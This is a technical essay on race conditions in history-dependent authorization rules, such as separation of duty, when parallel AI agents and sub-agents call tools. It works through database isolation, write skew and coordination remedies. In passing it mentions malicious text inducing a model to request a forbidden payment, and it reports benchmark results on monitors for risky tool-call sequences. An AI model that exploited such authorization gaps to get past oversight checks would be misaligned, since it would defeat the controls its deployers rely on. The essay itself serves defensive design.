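# Race conditions in history-based authorization of parallel AI agents

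## Rules about past actions and agents that act in parallel

Authorization is how a computer system decides whether a person or program may carry out an action. Under most authorization rules, the decision depends only on who is asking, for which action, and on which object. Under a history-dependent rule, it also depends on what has happened before. For instance, a company may forbid whoever changed a supplier's bank details from releasing a payment to that supplier, because someone who could do both could send the company's money to their own account.

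A rule about past actions works only if the record of those actions, the history, is up to date when the rule is checked. AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses actions and other software carries them out, can break this condition because one agent can issue several actions at once or start sub-agents that do. Two conflicting actions may then each pass a check against a history that does not yet contain the other. Programmers call this kind of fault, which depends on the accidental timing of concurrent operations, a race condition.

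In its eighth run, a purchasing agent has started two sub-agents. One calls the tool `change_bank_details(V17)`, where V17 is a vendor number, and the other calls `release_payment(V17)`. The company forbids any one accountable principal (the identity that answers for an agent and all its sub-agents) from doing both for the same vendor within 30 days, in either order.

### Separation of duty

The company's rule is a case of separation of duty, which banks and offices applied to their staff long before they applied it to software. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) describes it as requiring two or more people to share responsibility for completing a task. In the paper's example, a person who both creates and approves purchase orders can approve a phony one and pocket the money. If two people must take part, they would have to conspire to commit the fraud,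 which raises the risk of getting caught.

The static form uses roles, which are bundles of people, permitted actions and objects. Two roles exclude each other if nobody may ever belong to both. If an administrator makes "vendor maintenance" and "payments" mutually exclusive, the system can enforce the separation by checking membership lists, without any history. Simon and Zurko consider this impractical and unrealistic because people often have good reasons to act in both roles. For example, a clerk can maintain the record of vendor V17 and pay vendor V18 without doing any harm.

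Dynamic separation of duty lets people belong to two conflicting roles but restricts what they do in them. Its simplest version, which forbids having both roles active at the same time, is weak. Chadwick, Xu and colleagues, in *Multi-session Separation of Duties (MSoD) for RBAC*, describe a bank teller who is promoted to auditor and then audits the cash they handled as a teller. The teller never held both roles at once, so they broke neither the static rule nor the simple dynamic one. In another example, a clerk who prepares a tax-refund cheque may not also issue it, but may issue one that a colleague prepared. Both tasks belong to one role, so no rule about roles can express this restriction. Chadwick and colleagues conclude that the system has to keep a history of its decisions.

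Simon and Zurko call the version that does this history-based separation of duty. People may hold both roles, and the roles together may cover a whole business task, but no one may perform all the actions of the task on the same target. A conflict-of-duty rule, like the one in run 8, is the case with two actions. The history that it needs is conceptually a three-dimensional table of principals, actions and targets, where each cell holds a yes or a no: this principal did, or did not, perform this action on this target. (The 30-day limit needs a date in the cell as well.)

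Crampton (2003), in *Specifying and Enforcing Constraints in Role-Based Access Control*, strips the idea down further. To specify a rule, one lists the sets of events that must never all occur. To enforce it, one makes sure that no such set is ever complete. For each principal *u*, the set in run 8 would be

{ (*u*, change V17's bank details), (*u*, release a payment to V17) }

and the trouble starts when both members are in the history within 30 days of each other. Crampton leaves order out of his rules on the ground that the business application supplies it: no sensible application issues a cheque that nobody has raised. In run 8 the application supplies no order, since neither action presupposes the other, and the rule has to hold whichever comes first.

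The best-known history-dependent rule comes from finance. An analyst who holds inside information about one company must not advise its competitor. Brewer and Nash (1989), in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy*, put the files on each company into a dataset and the datasets of competing companies into a conflict-of-interest class. A new analyst may open anything. Once she has opened the dataset of Oil Company-A she may still open that of Bank-A, but not that of Oil Company-B, and had she begun with Oil Company-B, it would be Oil Company-A that was out of reach. Brewer and Nash keep a matrix *N* in which *N*(*u*, *c*) is true if user *u* has had access to object *c*. Writing *x* for an object's conflict class and *y* for its company, they grant user *u* access to object *r* if and only if

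$$(x_c \neq x_r) \ \text{or} \ (y_c = y_r) \quad \text{for every } c \text{ with } N(u,c) = \text{true}.$$

Granting the request then sets *N*(*u*, *r*) to true, so each decision reads the history, and each grant changes it for later decisions.

Brewer and Nash go on to prove that no user can ever hold the data of two competitors. Their proof assumes that the user accessed one object first, and infers that the matrix already showed this access when the system granted access to the second. That is true if requests arrive one at a time and every grant enters the matrix before the next check begins, but parallel calls may not meet these conditions. Later work did not dwell on this point either. Nguyen, Park and Sandhu (2013) observe in *A Provenance-based Access Control Model for Dynamic Separation of Duties* that the literature mostly takes the necessary history to be readily available and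 contains little on how a system captures and stores it.

### The path of a tool call

To change a bank account, for example, a language model produces a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, and the surrounding software runs the tool. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes this cycle in the company's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents. The model outputs one or more tool requests, and the SDK runs the tools and returns the results to the model for its next step. Each round trip is called a turn.

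Authorization should happen between the request for a tool call and its execution. An enforcement point holds the call while a decision point evaluates the rules and returns allow or deny. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) implements the enforcement point as a blocking hook, a function that the agent framework runs before every tool call and waits on for a result. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, provides a hook for this called `PreToolUse`, and the LangChain framework provides one called `on_tool_start`. Because the hook runs in the framework and not in the model's reasoning, it still blocks a forbidden payment when malicious text causes the model to request one. According to Anthropic, the model receives a rejection message as the tool's result after a denial, and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

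For a history-dependent rule the path has two more stations, one where the software reads the history and one where it writes to it. Peng (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, a paper with Xiaodi Wu, gives a minimal program for a spending limit. Transposed to run 8, it looks like this:

```
past = history.read(principal, vendor, days=30)
decision = decision_point.check(call, past)
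if decision == "allow":
    run_tool(call)
    history.add(principal, call, vendor)
```

The first line reads the history and the last line writes to it. The effect, meaning whatever the tool changes or discloses in the world, happens in between.

The second line explains why a good policy engine is not enough. Peng distinguishes stateless policies, which depend only on what comes with the request, from stateful ones, which read facts that the system maintains. For example, "No transfer above 10 credits" is stateless, while "No transfer that takes the team above its limit for the last 24 hours" is stateful. A stateless engine can apply the second rule, or the rule in run 8, if the caller looks up the history and attaches it to the request. But because the engine has only the history that the caller supplied, it cannot check whether that history is complete or up to date, and it cannot control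 other calls that are about to add to it.

Uchibeke's own specification, the Open Agent Passport, shows how this can happen by design. Its decision function takes the tool call, a signed credential with the agent's capabilities and limits, and a set of rules, and returns a decision and a signed log entry. It uses no outside state, so the same inputs always give the same answer, which helps anyone who has to reconstruct a decision later. But the function doesn't take earlier log entries as input. The sample credential in the paper contains a limit per transaction and a daily cap. The function can check the transaction limit from the call alone, but to check the daily cap it needs a running total, which the caller would have to supply. Some products do keep totals. Peng mentions Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which has a cost guard for each agent, and Omnigent, whose policies use cumulative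 spending per session or per user. Those counters cover cost, though, and a record of who changed which vendor's bank details is usually in another system.

### Where parallel calls come from

The simplest source of parallel actions is a single turn of a single model. In its developer guide, *Function calling*, OpenAI says that a model may request several functions in one turn and advises developers to assume that it will. Setting `parallel_tool_calls` to false limits each turn to at most one call. Otherwise the requests arrive together, and the developer decides whether to run them in parallel, since the developer's application executes them.

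Frameworks make that choice differently. Strands Agents, a toolkit for Python and TypeScript, runs all the calls of a turn concurrently unless the developer changes the setting. OpenHands runs one call at a time by default, labels parallel execution experimental, and warns of race conditions among tools that share state. In Anthropic's Agent SDK, tools that only read can run concurrently, while tools that modify state run in sequence, as do a developer's own tools unless the developer marks them as read-only. If a single agent had requested both calls of run 8 in one turn, this default would have kept their effects from overlapping. But it would protect the rule only if the check on the second call also waited until the first call was in the history.

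Models can also write programs that make the calls. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes how a model can write JavaScript that calls tools in parallel, uses loops and conditions, and keeps intermediate results within the program.

Run 8 involves sub-agents. According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, its coding agent Codex runs them in parallel with a default cap of six open threads, and by default a sub-agent cannot start its own sub-agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives a range for Claude Code from a few delegated tasks per turn to dozens or hundreds of agents per run when a script coordinates them. A third-party guide, *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*, puts the limit for such a script at 16 agents at once and 1,000 in total. Both products are mainly for programming, where the shared objects are files. A purchasing agent may well need fewer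 workers, but two are enough for the conflict. Anthropic describes sequential execution for the calls within one turn, but each sub-agent has its own turns, so that default does not order one sub-agent's calls relative to another's.

Agents can also collide without a common orchestrator. Anthropic describes a person handing independent tasks to separate sessions and checking on them later. Peng gives examples of business agents that issue refunds, reserve seats or make transfers against records that other agents also use. Two agents may debit different accounts but draw on the same team budget, so a database that checks only the accounts finds no conflict. The agents share the business record and the history, but they may run in different frameworks, so a framework's setting for parallel tools is not relevant here.

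### The accountable principal

The timing of the two calls matters only if the rule treats them as acts of the same party. Suppose the history lists the sub-agents of run 8 under separate names, 8a and 8b. When 8b asks to release the payment, the software checks whether 8b has changed V17's bank details, finds no such change, and allows the call. It would do the same if 8a had made the change a week earlier and the history had shown it ever since, so locking would not make the rule block the payment.

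Brewer and Nash saw the same danger in ordinary programs. They define a user as a human being who causes a transaction and warn against treating each pair of user and process as a separate subject, because a user could then reach two competitors' data by going through two processes. Simon and Zurko also want to group the principals that belong to one user, so that the separation applies between people and not just between accounts. With agents, the software must attribute each sub-agent's calls to the accountable principal before it consults the history.

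Current frameworks do some of this for other purposes. Anthropic's SDK counts sub-agents' spending toward the budget cap of the whole run, and Codex sub-agents inherit the parent's sandbox policy, which limits what an agent may access on the machine. Neither setting gives a payment system the identity of the principal accountable for a call. The deployer has to have the framework attach that identity to every call, because a model could name the wrong principal.

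The company must decide which runs and agents count as one principal, and its definition can be too narrow or too broad. If each run counted as a principal, run 9 would start with no history and could pay V17 tomorrow, although the rule covers 30 days. If all the company's agents counted as one principal, no agent could pay V17 for 30 days after any of them had changed the vendor's details. Brewer and Nash prove a similar result for analysts, that a firm needs at least as many analysts as there are companies in its largest conflict class. If a vendor needs both a change of details and a payment within 30 days, two principals must do the work, and an orchestrator could assign their duties before it starts. In run 8, both sub-agents act for the purchasing agent, which is the accountable principal across all its runs.

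### Transactions and serial order

The remedies for the race use terms from databases, which have long had to handle many users reading and writing the same records at once. A transaction is a group of reads and writes that the database treats as one unit. It ends either in a commit, which makes its changes permanent, or in an abort, which discards them.

An operation is atomic if it takes effect completely or not at all. If releasing the payment and adding it to the history form one atomic step, a crash cannot leave a released payment missing from the history. However, two transactions can still read the same history before either writes to it.

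A concurrent execution is serializable if it has the same outcome as some execution in which the transactions ran one at a time, in any order. If the payment and the change to the bank details in run 8 happen one at a time, the rule blocks whichever comes second.

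## How two calls can both pass the check

The minimal program in the previous section reads the history on its first line and adds to it on its last. The time between the two is the check-to-record gap. It starts when the software reads the history for a decision and ends when other checks can find the resulting action in the history. During the gap, the action is already under way, but no other check can take it into account.

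Suppose that a decision takes 5 milliseconds and each tool in run 8 takes 400. Sub-agent 8a changes the bank details, and 120 milliseconds later sub-agent 8b asks to release the payment.

| Time | 8a: `change_bank_details(V17)` | 8b: `release_payment(V17)` | History for V17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | The software reads the history | | empty |
| 5 ms | Allow; the tool starts | | empty |
| 120 ms | | The software reads the history | empty |
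| 125 ms | | Allow; the tool starts | empty |
| 405 ms | The tool finishes; the software records the change | | change |
| 525 ms | | The tool finishes; the software records the payment | change, payment |

Both decisions were correct for the history that the decision point received. At 405 ms the history changed and no longer supported the payment, but the payment went through anyway. Peng uses the term "stale authorization" for acting on an allow decision after the history that justified it has changed. Only one of the two authorizations has to go stale for this problem to occur. The change of bank details finished while the history was still empty, so it would have been fine on its own.

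If 8b's request had come 290 ms later, its check would have found the change and the decision point would have denied the payment. The same happens with the roles swapped, because the rule applies in either order. When the gaps are equal, both calls pass whenever the two reads of the history are less than one gap apart.

### Recording at decision time

An obvious fix is to record the action as soon as the decision point allows it, before the tool runs, which means swapping the last two lines of the program. This shrinks the gap from 405 ms to about 5 ms. In the table's schedule, the change is now in the history at 5 ms, so 8b's check finds it at 120 ms and the decision point correctly denies the payment.

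However, the software still reads the history before writing to it. If 8b's call arrives 2 ms after 8a's, its check reads an empty history because 8a's entry isn't written until 5 ms. 8b's entry follows at 7 ms. The two entries are separate rows, so a database that checks only for conflicting writes to the same row detects no conflict. A faster decision point would further shorten the gap between reading and writing but would not eliminate it.

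Recording early also means that the history lists every action the decision point has allowed, including some that never happen. If the bank rejects the new account number, the change fails, but its entry still blocks payments to V17 for 30 days unless something removes it.

A very short gap can also make the fault hard to find. Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, built a testbed called ShiftGuard, in which agents propose operations such as restarting a job or granting a role while other programs change the same database records. One safeguard they tried rereads the record just before writing, but in a separate statement. Under randomly timed load, at most 0.2% of attempts with this safeguard ended in an unsafe write. When the researchers timed the competing change to land between the second read and the write, 45.5% did, the same as with no safeguard. Five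 of the eleven test conditions contained a harmful change, so 45.5% means that every harmful change got through. A company that tested its payment system under ordinary load would probably see a rate of 0.2% or less and might conclude that the race was gone.

### How often calls overlap

For calls that have nothing to do with each other, a short calculation gives the chance of an overlap. Let conflicting calls arrive at random, at an average rate of *r* per second, and let the gap last *w* seconds. The probability that none arrives during the gap is e^(−rw), so the probability that at least one does is

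$$P = 1 - e^{-rw}.$$

With one conflicting call every 100 seconds (*r* = 0.01) and a gap of 0.4 seconds, this comes to about 0.4%. This figure includes only conflicting calls that start during the gap. Including those already under way when the gap begins doubles the window and raises the figure to about 0.8%.

The rate and the gap can both vary enormously:

| Gap | One conflicting call per 100 s | One conflicting call per second |
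|---|---|---|
| 5 ms (recorded at decision time) | 0.005% | 0.5% |
| 400 ms (recorded on completion) | 0.4% | 33% |
| 10 minutes (waiting for a person's approval) | 99.8% | practically 100% |

For a single vendor, even one conflicting call per 100 seconds is a high rate. If the company pays V17 once a day at a random time, the chance that a payment starts during the 400 ms of a change is about 1 in 200,000. A shared budget is at much greater risk of a conflict, because every agent that spends from it adds to *r*. The bottom row shows what Peng calls stale approval. A manager approves a purchase based on the budget available when the request came in, but other purchases have used it up by the time she clicks the button.

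The timed tests by Zheng and colleagues offer a rough check on the formula. Their competing programs changed records at random moments while an agent paused for a fixed time between reading and writing. With one program and a pause of 0.3 seconds, a change occurred during the pause in 5% to 10.5% of attempts, depending on the configuration, with an average of a little under 8%. Based on that average, the formula predicts about 27% for four programs, where the measured range was 24% to 35%, and 72% for sixteen, where it was roughly 70% to 79%. The formula is less accurate when the length of the pause changes. For one program and a pause of 0.05 seconds, it predicts 1.3%, but the measured average was only about 0.3%. The formula is therefore useful for estimating orders of magnitude, at least in this testbed, whose rules concern the state of a record and not a history of actions.

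The bigger weakness is the assumption of independence, because an agent's calls are rarely independent of each other. Suppose the purchasing agent starts 8a and 8b together, and each makes its call at some random moment in the next ten seconds. The chance that the two calls fall within 0.4 seconds of each other is then

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{0.4}{10}\right)^2 \approx 8\%,$$

about twenty times the first estimate. If a single model requests both calls in one turn and the framework runs them concurrently, their checks are perhaps a millisecond apart. With a gap of 400 ms they overlap practically every time, and with a gap of 5 ms they still will more often than not.

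The race can therefore occur without an attacker. A clerk who asks an agent to update V17's account and settle its open invoices gives it a legitimate reason to request both actions at once. Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* suggests that tools with side effects or shared state might be better run in sequence. Developers can follow this sensible advice only if they know which tools share state. Changing an address book entry and sending a payment look like separate jobs on separate systems, and the only thing they share may be a finance department rule.

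Agent software provides little protection underneath, either. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-systems textbooks in coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex CLI. They found 65 missing, including transactions.

### The race before AI agents

*Concurrent Enforcement of Usage Control Policies* (Janicke et al., 2008) described this race well before sub-agents existed. Its example has two users, alice and bob, and a file that either of them may read, but not both. If both ask before either read is recorded, both checks pass and both users read the file. Unlike in run 8, the two requests come from different principals. They conflict because the rule depends on the file's history, so attributing every call to the right person would not prevent the race. The extra read also can't be undone, whereas a company may be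 able to recall a payment.

*Fast Distributed Evaluation of Stateful Attribute-Based Access Control Policies* (Bui, Stoller and Sharma, 2017) describes a version with two decision servers. Companies A and B are competitors, and a Chinese Wall rule covers their documents. A devious user requests a company A document from one server and, at the same time, a company B document from the other. Both servers evaluate the rule against the initial state, in which the user has seen nothing, and both may grant access. In a serializable execution, a server would have to evaluate one request against the state as updated by the other, and would deny it.

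The servers in this example record each access when they grant it, so it shows that recording at decision time is not enough. Having two servers also complicates the definition of the gap. Bui and colleagues point out that when a database keeps several copies of its data, the secondary copies can be slightly out of date. An entry that one server has written may take a while to reach the copy that the other server reads, and for that other server the gap stays open until it does. (Their own contribution is an algorithm that coordinates such servers.)

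### MasuGate's first experiment

Peng and Wu built MasuGate to prevent stale authorization, and their first experiment with it demonstrates the race. MasuGate, a research prototype written in Python, sits between agents and the systems that carry out their actions. Policy authors write the rules in a small, restricted language. The operator of each business system declares which parts of the stored state, such as one team's budget, each rule reads and each action changes. MasuGate protects those parts from the time a rule reads them until the effect commits. It aims to provide policy-state serializability, a form of serializability for authorization decisions and their effects.

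The experiment runs a small and a large workload on a PostgreSQL database. In the small one, a team is close to its daily spending limit, and two agents start transfers at the same time. Either transfer alone would fit within the limit, but together they would exceed it. The transfers share only the team's budget. In the large workload, 256 transfers draw on a single budget that has room for 50.

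Peng and Wu compared six arrangements. Two check without coordinating: one evaluates the rule and then acts, while the other looks up the amount spent and passes it to Cedar, an existing policy engine, for the decision. The four that coordinate are a single global lock, a hand-written database transaction with the rule built in, and MasuGate in two modes, one using transactions and the other reservations. The figures for the large workload are averages over five runs, except for stale allows, which are given as the highest count in any run.

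| Arrangement | Committed, small workload (room for 1) | Committed, large workload (room for 50) | Denied, large workload | Stale allows, large workload (highest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check, then act | 2 | 79.4 | 176.6 | 30 |
| Cedar with a supplied total | 2 | 80.8 | 175.2 | 31 |
| Each of the four coordinated arrangements | 1 | 50 | 206 | 0 |

The uncoordinated checks stopped most of the excess transfers, because checks that ran once the budget was visibly full denied the rest. The overshoot of about 30 comes from transfers that had already read the old total when the budget ran out. A later test in the same paper uses 32 clients at once. If this one did too, all 32 could have read the total when 49 transfers were on record. One of their transfers would have fit within the budget, and the other 31 would have been stale allows, which matches the highest count in the table.

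On this reading, the size of the overshoot depends on how many calls run at once and hardly at all on the total number of calls. A company might accept exceeding a budget by a few transfers. But a conflict-of-duty rule forbids a pair of actions, so a single approval based on stale history is a complete violation.

In the second row, Cedar correctly applied the rule to the total the caller supplied, so the result doesn't show a defect in Cedar. The third row is evidence for coordination in general more than for MasuGate, since a plain global lock and a hand-written transaction produced the same counts. MasuGate's claimed advantages over those two are concurrency and keeping the rules separate from the program code.

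The paper is a preprint by the system's own designers, and scripts generated the load, with no live model choosing the actions. In the large workload, every transfer also competes for the same budget, which is the worst case. The experiment therefore shows that the race happens under heavy contention and that coordination removes it, but not how often a company's own purchasing agents would run into it. Peng also says the guarantee holds only if every relevant change passes through MasuGate. It no longer holds if an administrator's script writes directly to the same tables.

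### Similar faults with different remedies

Several other faults also involve a check that is out of date by the time the action takes effect. They are easy to confuse with the race in run 8, but fixing one of them may not prevent the race.

In the most familiar race condition, something changes a resource after an agent reads it and before the agent acts on what it read. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) fault. For example, the purchasing agent reads V17's account number, somebody else replaces the number, and the agent's next call pays into an account it never looked at. Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built a benchmark for this fault, TOCTOU-Bench, in *Mind the Gap*. They started with 97 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing test environment with simulated banking, Slack, travel and office tools, and kept the 66 that require at least two tool calls. They reviewed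 these by hand and found 56 in which an early call reads something that a later call assumes is unchanged. A task counted if it had this opportunity for a fault, whether or not anyone had exploited it.

They then tried three defences, with GPT-4o as the model:

- Rewriting the user's prompt to discourage risky sequences reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- A monitor that watches for risky pairs of tools, which GPT-4o had labelled from the tools' descriptions, detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's reference solutions and 14% of those in the agent's own plans.
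- Fusing two risky calls into a single tool, so that the model does not have to think in between, did far more for the timing. With all three defences in place, the average window fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.08.

The combination reduced the share of executed runs containing a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. Apart from the shorter window, these results are weak. Lilienthal and Hong attribute the monitor's poor results to its reliance on tool descriptions without the user's request or the agent's plan. Even perfect versions of these defences would not resolve run 8, because all three deal with the sequence of calls made by one agent. 8a and 8b each make a single call, so neither sequence contains a risky pair.

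*Mind the Gap* looks at the time between consecutive tool calls. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies the same kind of fault within a single step of a browser agent, when the page changes between the agent choosing where to click and the click landing.

The standard remedy for an altered resource is to give its record a version number and refuse the write if the number has changed. Run 8 shows why this isn't enough to enforce a rule about past actions. If the change of bank details happens first, V17's record gets a new version number, and a version check will stop the payment. But if the payment happens first, the vendor record stays the same, so a version check will allow the change of bank details, even though the rule forbids this order too.

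Permission can also change after the check. Suppose the finance department suspends all payments to V17 while the payment tool is already running. The agent has taken no conflicting action and the vendor record is unchanged, but the payment is no longer authorized. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gives the example of an owner who revokes the only approval for a software deployment at the last moment. The software and its destination are unchanged, so a version check on them passes. He also collected 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In five of them, an approval stayed in force after something it depended on had changed, such as a script being rewritten or a policy being tightened. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the approval had never covered what the agent did.

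Zheng and colleagues also tested a late revocation, placing it between the write and a permission check that ran earlier in a separate system. In this setup, 9.1% of all trials ended in an unsafe write. One solution is to put tool calls and rule changes into a single order. In *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026), both have to commit against the active version of the rule. If the rule change commits first, the system denies a call that relied on the old version. If the call commits first, the rule change has to be prepared again. In run 8, however, the rule never changes, so both calls would pass a check of its version.

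Finally, an agent may carry out the same action twice. For example, the payment system releases the money but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent tries again after a timeout. The usual protection is an idempotency key, a label that the caller attaches to an intended action so that the receiving system carries it out only once. Zheng and colleagues found that checking only for the key misses the case where somebody else has already done the same thing without it. The key also does not prevent the race in run 8, because the change and the payment are different actions and properly carry different keys. The conflict-of-duty rule would not stop the duplicate payment, because it does not forbid paying V17 twice.

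## What a correct outcome is, and which rules need coordination

Allowing both calls in run 8 breaks the company's rule. Refusing both would keep the rule, but V17's bank details would not be updated and V17 would not be paid, even though nothing the purchasing agent had done so far ruled out either call. A definition of the correct outcome has to exclude both mistakes.

### Policy-state serializability

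Peng takes the idea of a serializable execution and applies it to authorization. Consider all the calls that have ended in an allow or a deny. They are policy-state serializable ("policy state" is the paper's term for the history) if one can arrange them in a single order that meets five conditions:

1. The order respects real time. If one call ended before another began, it comes first. Calls that overlapped may go either way round.
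2. Every decision, whether allow or deny, is the one that the rules give for the history just before that call's place in the order.
3. Every allowed call has its effect at that place.
4. Denied calls have no effect.
5. Running the calls in this order would produce the same effects as the real execution and leave the same history behind.

In symbols, let $c_i$ be the *i*-th call in the order, $S_i$ the history just before it, $P$ the rules and $E$ the change that an effect makes to the history. Then the decision $d_i$ and the next history are

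$$d_i = P(c_i, S_i), \qquad S_{i+1} = \begin{cases} E(S_i, c_i) & \text{if } d_i = \text{allow} \\ S_i & \text{if } d_i = \text{deny.} \end{cases}$$

Run 8 begins with an empty history for V17, and its two calls can have four outcomes:

| Change of bank details | Payment | Order that explains the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| allow | deny | change, then payment |
| deny | allow | payment, then change |
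| allow | allow | none, because the rule forbids whichever call came second |
| deny | deny | none, because the call that came first met an empty history |

So the software must allow exactly one of the two calls, and either is acceptable. If the company would rather pay V17 than update its record, it has to state that preference in another rule or make the agent work in a fixed order.

The condition about real time matters when the calls do not overlap. Suppose the agent asks on Monday to change the bank details and the software refuses. On Tuesday the agent asks to release the payment, and the software allows it. The order "payment, then change" would fit both decisions, but it would justify Monday's refusal by a payment that nobody had requested yet. In the schedule from the previous section, the two calls overlapped, so either could correctly have been the one allowed.

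Peng's fifth condition requires each update of the history to match the effect that became visible. Software that records an action when it decides whether to allow it breaks this condition whenever an allowed action fails and its entry stays in the history.

Under this definition, a payment waiting for a manager's approval has no place in the order until the software finally allows or denies it, and it may never go through. The definition requires a single order only for the facts that the rules read, not for everything in the company's databases.

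### Conflicts that a comparison of writes misses

A common way to find conflicts between concurrent operations is to compare what they write. In run 8, this comparison comes up empty:

| Call | Its rule reads | Its effect writes |
|---|---|---|
| `change_bank_details(V17)` | the principal's payments to V17 | V17's vendor record and a new entry for the change |
| `release_payment(V17)` | the principal's changes to V17's bank details | the payment and a new entry for it |

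The two cells in the last column have nothing in common. The conflict runs diagonally, from what one call writes to what the other call's rule reads. Peng calls this a policy-induced conflict. Calls *i* and *j* conflict whenever $W_i$, everything the effect of call *i* writes, overlaps with $R_j$, everything the rules for call *j* read.

In run 8, the company forbids both paying after a change and making a change after a payment. Suppose it forbade only paying after a change. Checking the change would then require no reading of the history. If the calls overlapped and the software allowed both, the order "payment, then change" could explain the outcome only if the money went to the old account. If the payment tool looked up the account number after the change had gone through, the money went to the new account. Only the order "change, then payment" would explain that, and the rule forbids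 it, so no permitted order fits. This is also the fraud that the rule should prevent. Whether an outcome is correct therefore also depends on what a tool reads while it carries out an action.

MasuGate protects declared parts of the history, which Peng calls scopes. In run 8, the scope would be the purchasing agent's actions on V17. A call's scopes must cover what its rules read and what its tool reads and writes. Naming too many scopes makes some calls wait unnecessarily, while leaving out a required one makes the race condition possible again.

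If the scopes are complete, a short proof shows that the outcome is correct. The proof assigns each call a single instant, which is when its effect commits if the call is allowed, or when the software records the denial if it is not. Each instant lies between the beginning and end of its call, so sorting the calls by these instants respects real time. Any other call that could have changed the basis of a decision shares a scope with the call being decided, so the software must have made one wait for the other, set something aside in advance, or checked that the scope was unchanged. Each decision therefore matches the history just before its instant. The proof assumes that people declared the scopes correctly, which is its weak point in practice.

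### Write skew

An obvious remedy is to run the whole program, from reading the history to adding to it, in one database transaction. Whether this works depends on the isolation level, a setting that determines how much concurrent transactions can affect each other.

Many databases offer a level called snapshot isolation, which Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues (1995), in *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels*, defined. Each transaction reads the committed data as they stood when it started, along with its own writes. When it is ready to commit, the database checks whether any transaction that committed in the meantime wrote the same items. If one did, the later transaction aborts, a policy known as "first committer wins". For run 8, this leads to the following sequence:

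1. The transaction for the change starts. Its snapshot contains no payment to V17, so the rule allows the change.
2. The transaction for the payment starts. Its snapshot contains no change of V17's bank details, so the rule allows the payment.
3. The first transaction inserts a row for the change and commits.
4. The second transaction inserts a row for the payment. The database finds that the two transactions wrote different rows, and lets this one commit as well.

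Berenson and colleagues call this anomaly write skew. *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024) reduces it to the four operations r1[x] r2[y] w1[y] w2[x]. Here r1[x] means transaction 1 reads item *x*, and w1[y] means it writes item *y*. In run 8, *x* stands for the payments to V17 and *y* for the changes to its bank details.

In *Making Snapshot Isolation Serializable*, Fekete, Liarokapis and colleagues illustrate write skew with a married couple's two bank accounts, which hold 70 and 80. The bank lets either account go negative as long as the sum stays positive. Two transactions each read both balances, which total 150, and then withdraw 100, one from each account. Either withdrawal alone would have kept the sum positive, but together they leave the accounts at −30 and −20.

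Fekete and colleagues also work out when snapshot isolation can allow a non-serializable execution. If a transaction reads an item and an overlapping transaction writes its next version, the reader must come first in any serial order, because it didn't see the write. They call this relation an anti-dependency. In run 8, the change and the payment each read a history without the other, so each would have to come before the other. They prove that every non-serializable execution under snapshot isolation contains a cycle of dependencies that includes two consecutive anti-dependencies between overlapping transactions. Run 8 contains the smallest such cycle, with only two transactions.

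Plenty of business software never encounters these anomalies. Fekete and colleagues prove that TPC-C, a standard database benchmark, has none under snapshot isolation. There are also good reasons for a database to offer snapshot isolation. *Aurora DSQL* (Brooker, van der Merwe and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon database that currently supports no other level. A serializable database would also have to abort transactions when others had written what they read, and reads are much more common than writes. Brooker and colleagues acknowledge that write skew limits which business constraints transactions can enforce, and report that few customers of Amazon's older Aurora databases choose the serializable level for production.

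Even a developer who does choose it should check what the name means. Fekete and colleagues observed write skew on an Oracle database that they had set to "serializable", which was Oracle's name for a form of snapshot isolation. (Truly serializable versions of snapshot isolation exist. Cahill, Röhm and Fekete (2008), in *Serializable Isolation for Snapshot Databases*, describe one that does not require changes to the applications.)

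### Rows that do not exist yet

A simple fix for the couple's bank is to have each withdrawal from one account also mark the other account's row as if it were going to write to it. Oracle supports this with `SELECT FOR UPDATE`. The two withdrawals then conflict, and one of them aborts.

This doesn't work for run 8, because the check for past payments returns no rows. The only row that matters is the one 8b's transaction is about to insert, and 8a's transaction can't mark a row that doesn't exist yet. Database researchers call such rows phantoms. Berenson and colleagues define the problem as one transaction reading all the rows that satisfy some condition, and another then creating a new row that satisfies it.

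Fekete and colleagues give a similar example. A company assigns employees to projects and allows each person at most eight hours of work per day. Two transactions look up an employee's assignments for the same day, find none, and each insert a five-hour assignment. The employee now has ten hours of work that day. As in run 8, both transactions find no rows and then insert different ones, so marking the rows they found cannot prevent the conflict.

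Giving the two transactions something in common to write does help. Fekete and colleagues suggest a table with one row for each employee and day, holding the total number of hours. Both transactions must update this row, so the database detects the collision and aborts one of them. The equivalent for run 8 is one row for each principal and vendor, which every change and every payment must update. Brooker and colleagues likewise advise their customers to design tables so that two transactions that would together break a business rule must write the same data.

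A developer could easily miss this problem in testing. Under snapshot isolation, a transaction always reads from the same snapshot, so a program that checks the history again within the same transaction will find it still empty. Berenson and colleagues point out that snapshot isolation has no phantoms, if a phantom means a row that turns up when a transaction repeats its query.

### Why a conflict-of-duty rule needs coordination

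Snapshot isolation is only one mechanism, and a better one might conceivably enforce the rule without ever making one call wait for another. The following five statements show why it can't. They describe what the company might want from its decision points:

1. If the history is empty, the purchasing agent may change V17's bank details.
2. If the history is empty, the purchasing agent may release a payment to V17.
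3. The history must never contain both actions within 30 days of each other.
4. Each decision point answers from the history it has, without waiting for calls that others are handling.
5. Whatever a decision point has allowed stands, and eventually enters a history that all decision points share.

Now suppose one decision point receives the change and another receives the payment at the same moment, both with an empty history. The first has the same information it would have if nobody had asked for a payment, so by statements 1 and 4 it allows the change. Likewise, the second allows the payment by statements 2 and 4. By statement 5, both actions end up in the shared history, which contradicts statement 3, so no software can make all five statements true.

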